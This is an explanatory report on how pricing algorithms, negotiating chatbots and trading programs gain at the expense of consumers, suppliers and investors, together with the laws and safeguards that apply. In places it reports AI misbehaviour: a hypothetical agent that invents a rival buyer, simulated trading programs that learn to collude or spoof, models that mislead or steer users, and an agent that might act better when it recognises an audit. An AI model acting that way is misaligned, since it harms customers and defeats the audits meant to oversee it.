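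Random price tests can also cost customers money by helping a seller learn how much it can charge everyone. Suppose a box of crackers costs a shop $3. If 100 customers in one group buy it at $3.99, the shop earns $99. If 90 customers in a similar group buy it at $4.89, the shop earns about $170 and learns that the higher price is more profitable. Instacart advertised that its pricing software, Eversight, could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the grocer's extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Instacart's figures have not been independently checked, and they do not show how much of the gain came from higher prices. A shop can also use such tests to find out which prices to cut.

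Some discounts in the study also looked larger than they were. Everyone at one Safeway paid $4.99 for a bottle of ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some people and as much as $5.59 for others. Instacart acknowledged that food manufacturers advertising on its platform may use data on customers' behaviour to decide who gets a discount. Personal discounts, like personal prices, mean that people pay different amounts for the same product, but customers are less likely to object to them.

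Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, less than two weeks after the study came out, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Sellers can keep testing prices only while customers tolerate it, and here publicity ended the tests before any regulator did. But no single customer could have seen the price differences, which hundreds of volunteers found by comparing screenshots.

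To test whether a company infers what people would pay, researchers could set up many pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as a history of rushed orders, and compare the prices offered to each at the same moment. A consistent gap would show that the history affects the price. Researchers would then need the company's own records to find out whether its software used the history to predict willingness to pay.

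### Software that negotiates with suppliers

Companies have gone further in automating negotiation when they are the buyers. Walmart is the best-documented case. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in Canada with a chatbot from the software company Pactum. The chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers of goods that Walmart uses itself, such as shop equipment. It could trade concessions, such as longer notice before Walmart ended a contract in return for a discount.

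The chatbot reached a deal with 64% of the suppliers, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and secured average payment terms of 35 days. When it extended the system to other countries, it reported deals with 68% of suppliers and savings of 3%. These figures come from an account that Walmart managers helped write, so they need independent confirmation.

Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show that the chatbot bargains better than a person. Walmart had been giving many small suppliers standard terms because negotiating with them was not worth a buyer's time, so the savings may come from negotiating at all. A fair test would randomly assign similar suppliers to the chatbot, a human buyer or a standard offer.

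The savings also don't measure what suppliers lost. A supplier with a profit margin of 6% gives up a quarter of its profit if it cuts its price by 1.5% and gets nothing in return. Waiting another 30 days for payment costs it about another 0.7% of the bill if it borrows at 8% a year. But a supplier that values a longer notice period, or wins more orders, could gain overall. Many suppliers told Walmart that they liked the system. The suppliers' acceptance suggests that most of them preferred the deal to the alternative, but the alternative may have been to risk losing one of their largest customers. Nobody can calculate how the two sides split the surplus without knowing the suppliers' costs and walk-away values.

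The shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone have also used automated negotiation with suppliers. Buyers and software companies mostly publicise savings, completed deals and time saved, all measured from the buyer's side. No independent study has established whether suppliers to these three companies gained or lost overall. The early systems could negotiate only within a limited set of permitted trades, so their results are weak evidence of how a current language model that can argue freely would perform.

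### What language model negotiators take from consumers

No published field study measures what share of the surplus goes to language models when they negotiate with consumers. The petrol study measured margins, the Instacart study measured list prices, and Walmart's suppliers are businesses, not consumers. The closest evidence on bargaining with individuals comes from students who sold an imaginary property to GPT-5 and from Anthropic employees whose agents traded with each other.

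A retailer could easily run the missing study. It would randomly assign some customers to a sales agent and others to a fixed price, then compare what they paid, how many bought, and how many later returned the goods. This would show whether the agent raised or lowered the average price. To estimate how the surplus was split, the retailer would also need to know what customers were willing to pay. It could estimate this by randomly varying the fixed price and recording how many people bought at each price. Retailers that use sales agents may already run similar comparisons, but they have little reason to publish the results.

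## Financial markets and trading counterparties

Unlike a shopper buying eggs, an investor buying a share does not know what it will turn out to be worth to her, and the seller may have a better idea. She can therefore lose money even if the price is competitive and nobody deceives or pressures her. This problem, called adverse selection, is probably the main way a program with better information profits from a poorly informed person on an exchange, where orders are anonymous.

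### The cost of knowing less

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, modelled a dealer who quotes an "ask" price, at which he will sell one share, and a "bid" price, at which he will buy one. Some customers know something about the share's value, while the rest trade for other reasons, such as saving for retirement or paying for a house. The dealer cannot tell the two groups apart, and competition keeps his average profit at zero.

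Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110, and a fifth of a dealer's customers know which. These informed customers buy if it is worth 110 and sell if it is worth 90, while the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. If the share is worth 110, the chance that the next customer buys is 60%, which is the informed 20% plus half of the other 80%. If it is worth 90, the chance is 40%. A purchase therefore raises the probability that the share is worth 110 from 50% to 60%, and raises its expected value from 100 to 102. The dealer has to ask 102 to break even, and by the same reasoning he bids 98.

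An uninformed customer buys a share at 102 or sells it at 98 when it is worth 100 on average, so she loses an average of 2. An informed customer gains 8. Of every ten customers, the eight uninformed ones lose a total of 16 to the dealer, who loses the same amount to the two informed ones.

Glosten and Milgrom note that informed traders need not be insiders and may simply be good at processing public information. That would describe a program that reads a company's results in a second and judges them well. In this example, an uninformed customer's average loss is 10 times the informed share of customers, so if better software raises that share from 20% to 40%, the loss doubles from 2 to 4.

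Uninformed customers can stay away, but if enough of them do, the market closes. Suppose trading is worth 3 to each of them. Once more than 30% of customers are informed, trading costs the uninformed more than 3 and they leave. The dealer then faces only informed customers, and would lose to them at any price between 90 and 110. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a closure can last, because the trades that would have revealed the information no longer happen.

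Informed trading also corrects prices. After one purchase, the dealer in the example raises his bid to 100 and his ask to 103.85. According to *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), the rule "more informed traders, wider spread" needs modifying once the spread between bid and ask can change over time. If half of the customers are informed instead of a fifth, the first spread is 10 instead of 4. But once purchases outnumber sales by three, the spread is 1.8 instead of 2.9. Better-informed opponents therefore cost an investor most just after news breaks. If she waits, they may cost her less than less-informed opponents would.

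Her losses also depend on how often she trades. If she loses 0.02% on each trade, investing £5,000 once a month costs her £12 a year, while trading the same sum ten times a day costs her about £2,500 a year.

### Races between fast traders

A trader can also be better informed for only an instant. Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a share at 102 when public news makes it worth 103. Everyone has the same news, so the outcome depends on whether the dealer can cancel the offer before a faster firm accepts it.

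Ordinary trading records show only the winner of such a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data comprised 2.2 billion messages covering the FTSE 350 companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

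Races in the 100 largest companies' shares happened about once a minute per share. They most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of all trading volume. The average race was worth half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races act as a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and that market rules that eliminated them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They put the total for the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, but they extrapolated that figure from one exchange a decade ago, so it is much less certain than the London figures.

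No human takes part in these races. Dealers who expect to lose some of them widen their spreads, and other investors pay the difference. Each small investor loses very little and would gain nothing by becoming a little faster.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the race for trading speed as a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing to the others, though all would be better off if none did. One remedy is to collect orders over a short interval and fill them all at a single price, so that arriving a microsecond earlier gives no advantage, but then no price can form between auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange used frequent auctions until 2020, then switched to continuous trading. According to research that Aldridge cites, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate.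 But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

### Algorithms can also make trading cheaper

By the late 2000s, programs had replaced people as the dealers on most exchanges. A 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues, cited in Aldridge's survey, found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Later research found that fast traders mostly pushed prices towards their lasting level and traded against temporary errors. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, however, fast traders worsened a sudden fall in US share prices that they had not started.

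These findings are compatible with the cost of races, because spreads can be narrower than they were under human dealers and still wider than they would be without races. For an investor who trades a few times a year, the narrowing probably matters more, so the arrival of superhuman opponents may well have left her better off.

The rules of the exchange also protect poor strategists. Aldridge describes an experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs that bid at random, but could not trade at a loss, captured nearly as much of the possible gain as human traders did. The experiment measured total gain, so it is weak evidence of how a random bidder fares against a clever one. A ban on loss-making trades also works only if traders know what the goods are worth to them, and an investor facing adverse selection does not know this.

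### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Competition among informed traders limits their profits, because their buying pushes the price towards the true value. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs would learn to compete less.

Suppose most people expect a share to be worth $100, two firms know that it is worth $110, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. The paper's formulas imply that if the firms compete, they buy 3,333 shares each, the price rises to $106.67, and each earns about $11,100. If each bought only 2,500, the price would stop at $105 and each would earn $12,500. But either firm could then buy 3,750 instead, earning about $14,100 and leaving the other with $9,400. Like sellers who keep prices high, the firms earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more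 by buying extra while the other holds back.

In the simulation, two Q-learning programs replaced the firms. They used the same basic method as the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied. In each round, the programs received the exact value of a new asset and chose from 15 order sizes. Their memory held only the previous round's price and value, and they had no information about who else was trading. The market also contained people trading at random, investors who bought more when the price was low but ignored news, and a dealer who learned from past data how to set prices. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

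The programs earned more than competing firms would across a wide range of conditions. How they did this depended mainly on how much the price revealed about their orders. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, a large price move reliably indicated that someone had traded aggressively. The programs held back as long as prices moved moderately, but after a large move they all traded aggressively for a while, so a program that broke this pattern no longer benefited from its rival holding back.

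The two programs learned this rule by trial and error, without being programmed to follow it. While they were still choosing at random, large orders earned the most, so both began by trading aggressively against each other, and their profits fell. Through occasional experiments, they then learned that smaller orders earned more after a moderate price move. Smaller orders produced more moderate price moves, which reinforced the behavior.

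When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for collusion through punishment to work, but the programs still traded cautiously. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as many random traders happen to be buying. The price overshoots, the program loses heavily, and it sharply lowers its estimate of what large orders earn. It then seldom places another, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result distorts the estimate for less time, because the program repeats the order and soon learns what such orders usually earn. Both programs end up too cautious, which happens to raise their joint profit. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the version with punishment collusion through "artificial intelligence".

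A single remedy may not work for both collusion sustained by punishment and collusion caused by a bias against large orders. More random trading makes punishment harder but strengthens the bias. Making the programs care less about future profits weakens the first kind of collusion but barely affects the second. Having more informed programs reduces both kinds, so keeping the market open to new competitors looks like the safer policy.

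More collusion left prices in the simulated market further from true values and made the market less liquid, meaning that orders moved the price more. In the two-firm example, collusion leaves the price $5 short of the share's value instead of $3.33 and raises the firms' joint profit from about $22,200 to $25,000. The people who trade with them lose the extra $2,800.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without a secret agreement. The objection has some merit as a point about terminology, and Calvano and colleagues' definition would also exclude the version without punishment. It also carries weight in law, as it does for tacit collusion between sellers of goods. But other traders lose the same amount whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

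The time the programs need is a bigger problem. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during trading hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms commonly train such programs in simulated markets first. But Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs initially lost most of their extra profit when paired with unfamiliar partners.

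All the evidence that these trading programs collude comes from simulation. A regulator that can see which firm placed each order could look for the punishment pattern in real markets by checking whether informed firms trade more aggressively after large price moves than the news alone would justify. Collusion without punishment would be harder to detect, because an overly cautious program looks much like a sensibly careful one.

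### Language models as traders and advisers

Language models have different weaknesses from programs that learn by trial and error. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested models in a type of simulated market where people often produce bubbles. The models generally priced the asset close to its true value and produced only mild bubbles. Their strategies varied less than people's.

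This similarity could be dangerous even if each model trades sensibly. When investors disagree, those who panic can sell to others who see a chance to buy. If thousands of agents run on the same few models and interpret a headline the same way, they may all try to sell at once. A faster program that could predict their reaction could sell first and buy back from them at a lower price.

In repeats of classic herding experiments, language models relied more on private information than people had, but they could follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit. In other experiments, models kept to their trading instructions even when this lost them money. An opponent who worked out those instructions could exploit the models.

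A small investor who asks a chatbot about a company may understand the company better, but she is informed in Glosten and Milgrom's sense only if she knows more than the price already reflects. If a dealer can ask the same model the same question, his quotes will already reflect the answer. A chatbot is more likely to save her money by talking her out of frequent trading or into a cheaper fund than by picking shares. It could also steer her decisions, as Gemini did in Google DeepMind's experiment with an imaginary investment service.

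There is little direct evidence on how much small investors gain or lose this way. A broker could provide it by offering an AI assistant to randomly chosen customers and comparing their returns, after costs, with other customers' returns. The trial would need to run for years, because investment returns over a few months depend mostly on luck.

### When the dealer knows the customer

Much trading in bonds, currencies and derivatives takes place directly between a dealer and a customer. Aldridge places these bilateral markets among the most opaque, where prices come from search and bargaining. A customer typically asks one or more dealers for a quote, increasingly through an electronic system. The dealer knows who is asking and can tailor the price to that customer, which a dealer cannot do on an anonymous exchange.

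This can help a customer who knows little. In the example with values of 90 and 110, a dealer who is sure that a customer is uninformed can sell to her at 100 instead of 102 without losing money. Small investors in the United States benefit in a similar way. Their brokers send many of their orders to specialised trading firms instead of an exchange, and those firms can offer slightly better prices because small investors rarely know more than the firms do.

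A dealer may know that a customer has nowhere else to go. Suppose a company has to buy euros today to pay a supplier, always calls the same bank, and would pay up to 103 for euros worth 100. The bank can charge nearly 103, whereas competition would bring the price down to about 100. As with personalised prices in shops, software that recognises customers helps them if dealers compete but can hurt them otherwise. The bank may also know much better than the company what the product is worth.

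Asking more dealers also reveals the order to more of the market. If the company asks five banks to quote for a very large purchase, the four that lose learn that a big buyer is in the market, and their programs may raise prices before the winner has finished buying. A customer with a small order should usually ask many dealers, but one with a large order may do better asking only two or three.

Aldridge treats bargaining by AI agents as a descendant of these markets. Such bargaining would make the dealer's advantage depend on negotiation as well as information. A bank's agent could learn from thousands of conversations which customers accept the first quote. GPT-5's result against business students suggests that such an agent could bargain well, though the students knew their own walk-away values, which a company buying a complicated derivative may not.

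### Who the rules protect

European Union and UK rules sort a financial firm's customers into three groups. Retail clients, including most individuals, get the most protection. Advice has to suit their circumstances, and in the UK a firm must also act to deliver good outcomes for them. Professional clients get less, because the firm may assume they have the relevant experience. Eligible counterparties, such as banks, insurers and governments, get the least, but the firm must still treat them honestly and communicate fairly.

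The categories reflect a customer's size and experience but not how good the software on the other side is. A company treasurer who counts as a professional may have dealt competently with human salespeople for years and still be outmatched by an agent that has analysed every quote she has accepted. A regulator could make some duties depend on the information gap between the two sides, but that gap is much harder to measure than a company's balance sheet.

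Firms that carry out orders for retail or professional clients also owe them "best execution", a duty to seek the best result available. For a retail client, this mainly means the total price after costs. US brokers have a similar duty. These duties protect a customer from a broker who accepts a poor price, but not from adverse selection. If the best ask in the market is 102, a broker who buys at 102 has met the duty, and the uninformed customer still loses 2 on average. In bilateral markets, the EU and UK duty may not apply if the customer is shopping around for quotes instead of relying on the dealer. A dealer's agent that wins a customer's trust might therefore create a duty that the dealer would not otherwise owe.

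Insider dealing laws forbid some informed trading, depending on where the information came from. A director who trades on unpublished results breaks the law, but trading on a program's prediction of the same results from public data is legal, even though the person on the other side loses just as much. This difference is justified because rewarding research, unlike rewarding leaks, makes prices more accurate.

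Manipulation is harder to judge when the trader is a program. Suppose a firm wants to sell 10,000 shares. Its program places very large buy orders slightly below the market price, other programs treat them as a sign of demand, and the price rises by 2p. The program then sells the shares for an extra £200 and cancels the buy orders. This is called "spoofing", which US futures law defines as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A person who does this intends to cancel the orders, but a program that has learned by trial and error only that this sequence earns money may have no intent in the legal sense, and its owner may not know what it has learned.

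EU and UK market abuse rules depend less on intent. Orders that give a false or misleading signal can count as manipulation whatever the trader intended, although criminal cases still generally require proof of intent. These rules suit learning programs better because a regulator can judge the orders themselves. They also require firms to test their trading algorithms and be able to shut them down. However, they do not clearly cover two programs that have each learned to place smaller orders, because small orders do not mislead anyone.

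### Where regulators stand

The Bank of England has said the most about autonomous trading. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Members of parliament accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed and said in April 2026 that it was running simulations and scenarios, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

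Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She suggested that markets might need the equivalent of a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. She also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve every action. In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers of Reuters described this as a possible change of course, because the Bank had said for years that existing rules were sufficient.

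By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). This is consistent with what he told parliament, since he was describing what such agents could do. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that he gave a similar warning in 2024 and added that heads of trading would be held responsible for what their systems did. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single AI agents and groups of them.

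International bodies have moved more slowly. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, but its recommendations are not binding. In March 2025, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a consultation report on the uses and risks of AI in capital markets and left possible recommendations for later.

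US regulators have relied mainly on rules that apply to any technology. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures and many derivatives, advised firms in December 2024 that existing obligations cover their use of AI. In June 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew a proposal that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that steers investors. It also withdrew its own proposed best execution rule, leaving the industry's existing rule in place. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

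Central banks worry mostly about crashes, but investors could also lose to programs that quietly take a little more from every trade, and these could operate for years in a calm market. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, will observe language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden said the Bank of England wanted to learn which features of agents make them herd. The same simulation could measure exploitation if the researchers added uninformed investors and recorded how much each group won or lost.

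## Consumer protection: the law and proposed safeguards

American and EU consumer law restrict false statements, certain kinds of pressure and, occasionally, extreme prices, but neither forbids a seller to negotiate better than the buyer. Suppose AI agents handle the three used-car sales described earlier. One agent bargains hard but truthfully, and another invents a rival buyer. The third infers from a customer's messages that her old car no longer runs and that she needs another today, and charges her $13,000 for one that sells elsewhere for about $9,500.

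### Three sales under existing law

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading statements and aggressive practices that would lead an average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made.

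Two other rules could matter. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting certain vulnerabilities, if significant harm is likely. An American court can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" contract, usually only if both the terms and the bargaining process were seriously unfair.

| | Hard but truthful | Invented rival | Price raised for distress |
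|---|---|---|---|
| US deception and unfairness rules | Lawful | Deceptive | Possibly unfair |
| EU unfair practices rules | Lawful, short of harassment | Misleading | Unlawful only if distress impairs her judgement |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Lawful | Probably too little harm | Probably outside the ban |
| Unconscionability | Enforceable | Buyer can rely on misrepresentation instead | Price probably not extreme enough |

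*How each set of rules would probably apply to the three car sales.*

A truthful agent faces little legal risk, because a seller doesn't have to reveal the lowest price he would accept. Its main risk is persistence, which is a factor under EU law in deciding whether a practice is aggressive. Software can keep asking indefinitely, and an agent that sends thirty messages in an evening to a customer who has already refused may have gone from hard bargaining to harassment.

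Inventing a rival buyer is the easiest of the three to condemn. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a competing offer of $10,000 a year, although some older decisions had treated such claims as ordinary sales talk. Neither the FTC nor an EU regulator has to prove that the firm meant to deceive, so a firm gains no legal protection by giving its agent a false cost figure to repeat and no information showing that it is false. Buyers seldom discover such lies, but an AI seller can leave a full transcript, and an investigator could check each claimed offer against the firm's files.

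The $13,000 sale is much harder to bring within the rules, because the agent doesn't lie and the customer knows what she is paying. Under the EU directive, exploiting a misfortune counts as aggressive only if the misfortune is grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. The car is worth $14,000 to her today, so she is judging well when she buys it for $13,000. The AI Act covers people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Under the European Commission's guidelines, temporary unemployment can count as such a situation, but a broken-down car probably doesn't, and the agent has not obviously distorted her behaviour.

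Unconscionability looks more promising because American courts consider whether the buyer had a meaningful choice, but they also consider the price. In 1969 a New York court found it unconscionable to charge a couple on welfare $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth $300. The car's markup is much smaller, at 37% over the market price. German law voids contracts that exploit someone's predicament, which fits this sale well, but German courts generally look for a price of about double the market value.

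The law protects ships in distress better than it protects drivers. In 1903 a tug's captain demanded £1,000 before he would throw a rope to a ship in danger, and an English court cut the sum to £200. The case resembles Locke's example of the anchor, but the rule it applied is part of the law of salvage at sea. Most American states also limit price rises after officials declare an emergency. Such laws would cover Locke's example of a town close to famine, where he saw no injustice in the high price, but they don't protect a buyer whose emergency is hers alone.

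That leaves the FTC's unfairness test. An extra $3,500 is a substantial harm to one person. Whether she could reasonably have avoided it depends on whether another dealer would have sold her a similar car that afternoon for $9,500 and whether she had any reason to suspect that the quote was personalised. The FTC's latest inquiry into personalised prices began only in October 2026, so it is still uncertain how the agency would treat such a sale.

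### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. One reason given in the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is that the existing rules predate personalisation and the trade in consumers' data. Direct application would also let the Commission enforce the rules itself. It could fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

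Two of its provisions are relevant to the $13,000 car. Article 5 would widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include someone in a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Article 13 would ban profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

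The buyer whose car has broken down would probably still fall outside this protection, because the new definition, like the old rule on aggressive practices, depends on impaired judgement. Lawmakers could close the gap by also covering people who urgently need something and have no practical alternative, though they would have to decide how urgent a need must be, so that minor needs don't qualify.

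Another difficulty is showing that the seller knew a customer was vulnerable. Suppose a retailer trains its agent on profit alone, and the agent learns to quote higher prices to people who write short, hurried messages. The retailer could argue that it did not know, because the agent never labelled anyone as vulnerable and no manager decided to charge these customers more. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the proposal would not oblige sellers to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which narrows the ban further. A rule based only on the prices people were quoted, as the market abuse rules are based on orders, would be harder to escape.

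The proposal also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents and personalised prices are concerned.

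None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so even if the two agree within a year, no seller would have to comply before late 2028.

### Pricing laws in New York and California

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, a month after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price must state beside it, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1,000. Insurers and many financial firms, among others, are exempt.

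A customer can learn from the label that her price is personal, but not whether it is higher or lower than other people's. The same sentence would appear beside a $13,000 quote to the desperate buyer and an $8,900 quote to someone the dealer hoped to tempt. EU law has required online sellers to give a similar notice since 2022. Neither rule limits what the seller can charge. A customer who sees the label could use another browser or a friend's phone to get a second quote, which may be the label's most practical benefit.

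California's law instead deals with competition. Since January 2026, its antitrust statute has specifically prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. This fits the accusations against RealPage, the rental software company, but fits the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues much less well, because there was no agreement between them. The law does not cover a single retailer that works out what each customer would pay.

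### When software makes the contract

An AI agent is not a legal person, so its deals bind the person or firm that uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of the deal or reviewed it. Firms are also responsible for what their agents tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

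The same principle can hurt a shopper. Suppose she tells her agent to spend no more than $500 on a television and it buys one for $900. A shop that didn't know about the limit can probably hold her to the purchase, because she gave the agent the means to buy. She could ask the agent's developer to pay the difference, but the developer's terms of service may well exclude such claims. The EU's new product liability rules, which start to apply on December 9, 2026, cover software but compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a bad bargain. Roberts (2026) notes in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that it is still unclear who should pay when an agent makes a rogue purchase or commits fraud.

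Agents also make mistakes that other agents can exploit. Courts generally will not let a buyer hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake, such as a new car for $1. If the buyer is a program, a court has to decide what counts as its knowledge. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led one trading program to sell to other traders at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended, and upheld the trades because he had not set out to profit from such a mistake.

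By that reasoning, a seller could often keep the money if its agent happened to get a shopper's agent to accept a loss-making contract. A developer that deliberately trained its agent to seek such contracts would be in a weaker legal position. Such cases could be common, since the weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment regularly accepted contracts at a loss.

Ordinary contract law already provides a usable way to decide who is bound when AI agents deal with each other, but no settled way to divide the loss between a user, the company that built her agent and the firm on the other side. The claim in the headline of Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* that "the legal frameworks don't exist" for such dealings is therefore overstated. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, asked for clearer rules on AI contracting in *Towards the Digital Fairness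 Act* (2026).

### Disclosure

The simplest safeguard is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The EU's AI Act has required this since August 2026, except where it is obvious that they are, and since 2019 California has prohibited using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying things. Experiments suggest that disclosure offers little protection. Claude misled quiz takers even though most of them recognised it as an AI, and warnings and labels made little difference to shoppers whose chatbot was promoting certain ebooks.

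People still have a right to know when they are talking to an AI, if only so that they don't mistake it for a person and feel sorry for it. But information about the deal would probably protect them better. The law could require a car dealer's AI agent to show the median price that other customers paid for the same model in the past month. A buyer who saw $9,500 beside her $13,000 quote would at least know to call another dealer. Researchers could repeat Salvi and colleagues' ebook experiment with price labels of this kind.

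### Limits on personal data

Limits on data directly reduce the seller's advantage, since an agent can't charge a buyer more for distress it can't detect. EU equality law already prohibits pricing based on characteristics such as race or sex, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*. Data protection law also requires disclosure of significant automated decisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. BEUC wants to go further and prevent most pricing based on tracking or profiling.

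Buyers can gain when a seller knows a little about them, so a total ban would have drawbacks, such as ending student discounts offered through profiling. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published by the privacy think tank CIPL, argues that rules on vulnerability duplicate existing law and themselves harm privacy. The privacy objection has some merit, because a seller must identify vulnerable people in order to treat them differently. It is weaker against a ban that applies to everybody's data.

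A ban that covered only price increases would be easy to evade. A dealer could list every car at $13,000 and give a $3,500 discount to everyone who isn't desperate. In a negotiation, the most revealing data may come from the customer herself. If she writes that she needs the car by Monday, a ban on tracking would not help her. Legislators could require the firm to keep the customer's messages away from the program that sets the agent's minimum price. The agent could then answer her questions and still lower its price too slowly, but it could not go above a ceiling set without reference to her.

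### The right to cancel

EU consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. US federal law gives buyers three business days, mainly for sales at home or at temporary locations, and does not cover ordinary online purchases. A 2025 California law gives buyers three days to return many used cars.

A cancellation period works well when an agent has rushed someone into a purchase they soon regret. It does less for a customer who never learns that they overpaid, and people in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker agent had cost them money. It also does little for a buyer who needs a car for work, because returning it leaves them without one. EU cancellation rules exempt flights and hotel rooms for fixed dates, whose prices change frequently.

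AI agents acting for buyers could make this old right much stronger. An agent could keep checking prices for 14 days after each purchase and cancel if it found the same item for less. Sellers would then have to compete on price after the sale as well as before it. But if millions of agents did this, shops would face many more returns and would either raise prices or lobby to narrow the right.

### Auditing the agent

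Auditors could test a firm's agent for unfair pricing by sending it pairs of simulated customers who differ only in one remark, such as "my car died this morning", and checking whether that remark raises the price. This comparison would be more informative than the agent's share of the surplus, which is a poor guide to unfairness on its own because the neediest buyers can appear to get the best deals.

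This test is quick to run when the seller is software. If prices in such conversations typically vary by about $400, some 250 conversations with the remark and 250 without it would usually reveal a $100 difference in the average price. An auditor could run them all in an afternoon, which no inspector could do with human salesmen. The auditor can also set the most each simulated buyer will pay, so it doesn't have to guess that limit.

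The agent might recognise a test and behave better during it, and an audit would soon be out of date if the firm changed the agent's instructions every week. Regulators would therefore need to check records of real sales as well. They would also have to decide what counts as failing. A gap of $100 between otherwise identical buyers is easier to call unfair than a seller's share of 60%, because a good human negotiator might also get that share.

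### The case for a buyer's agent

These safeguards all restrain sellers, but the economist Lionel Page expects more benefit from strengthening buyers. In *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (2026), he argues that AI will help people search for products, understand what they are buying and defend themselves when something goes wrong.

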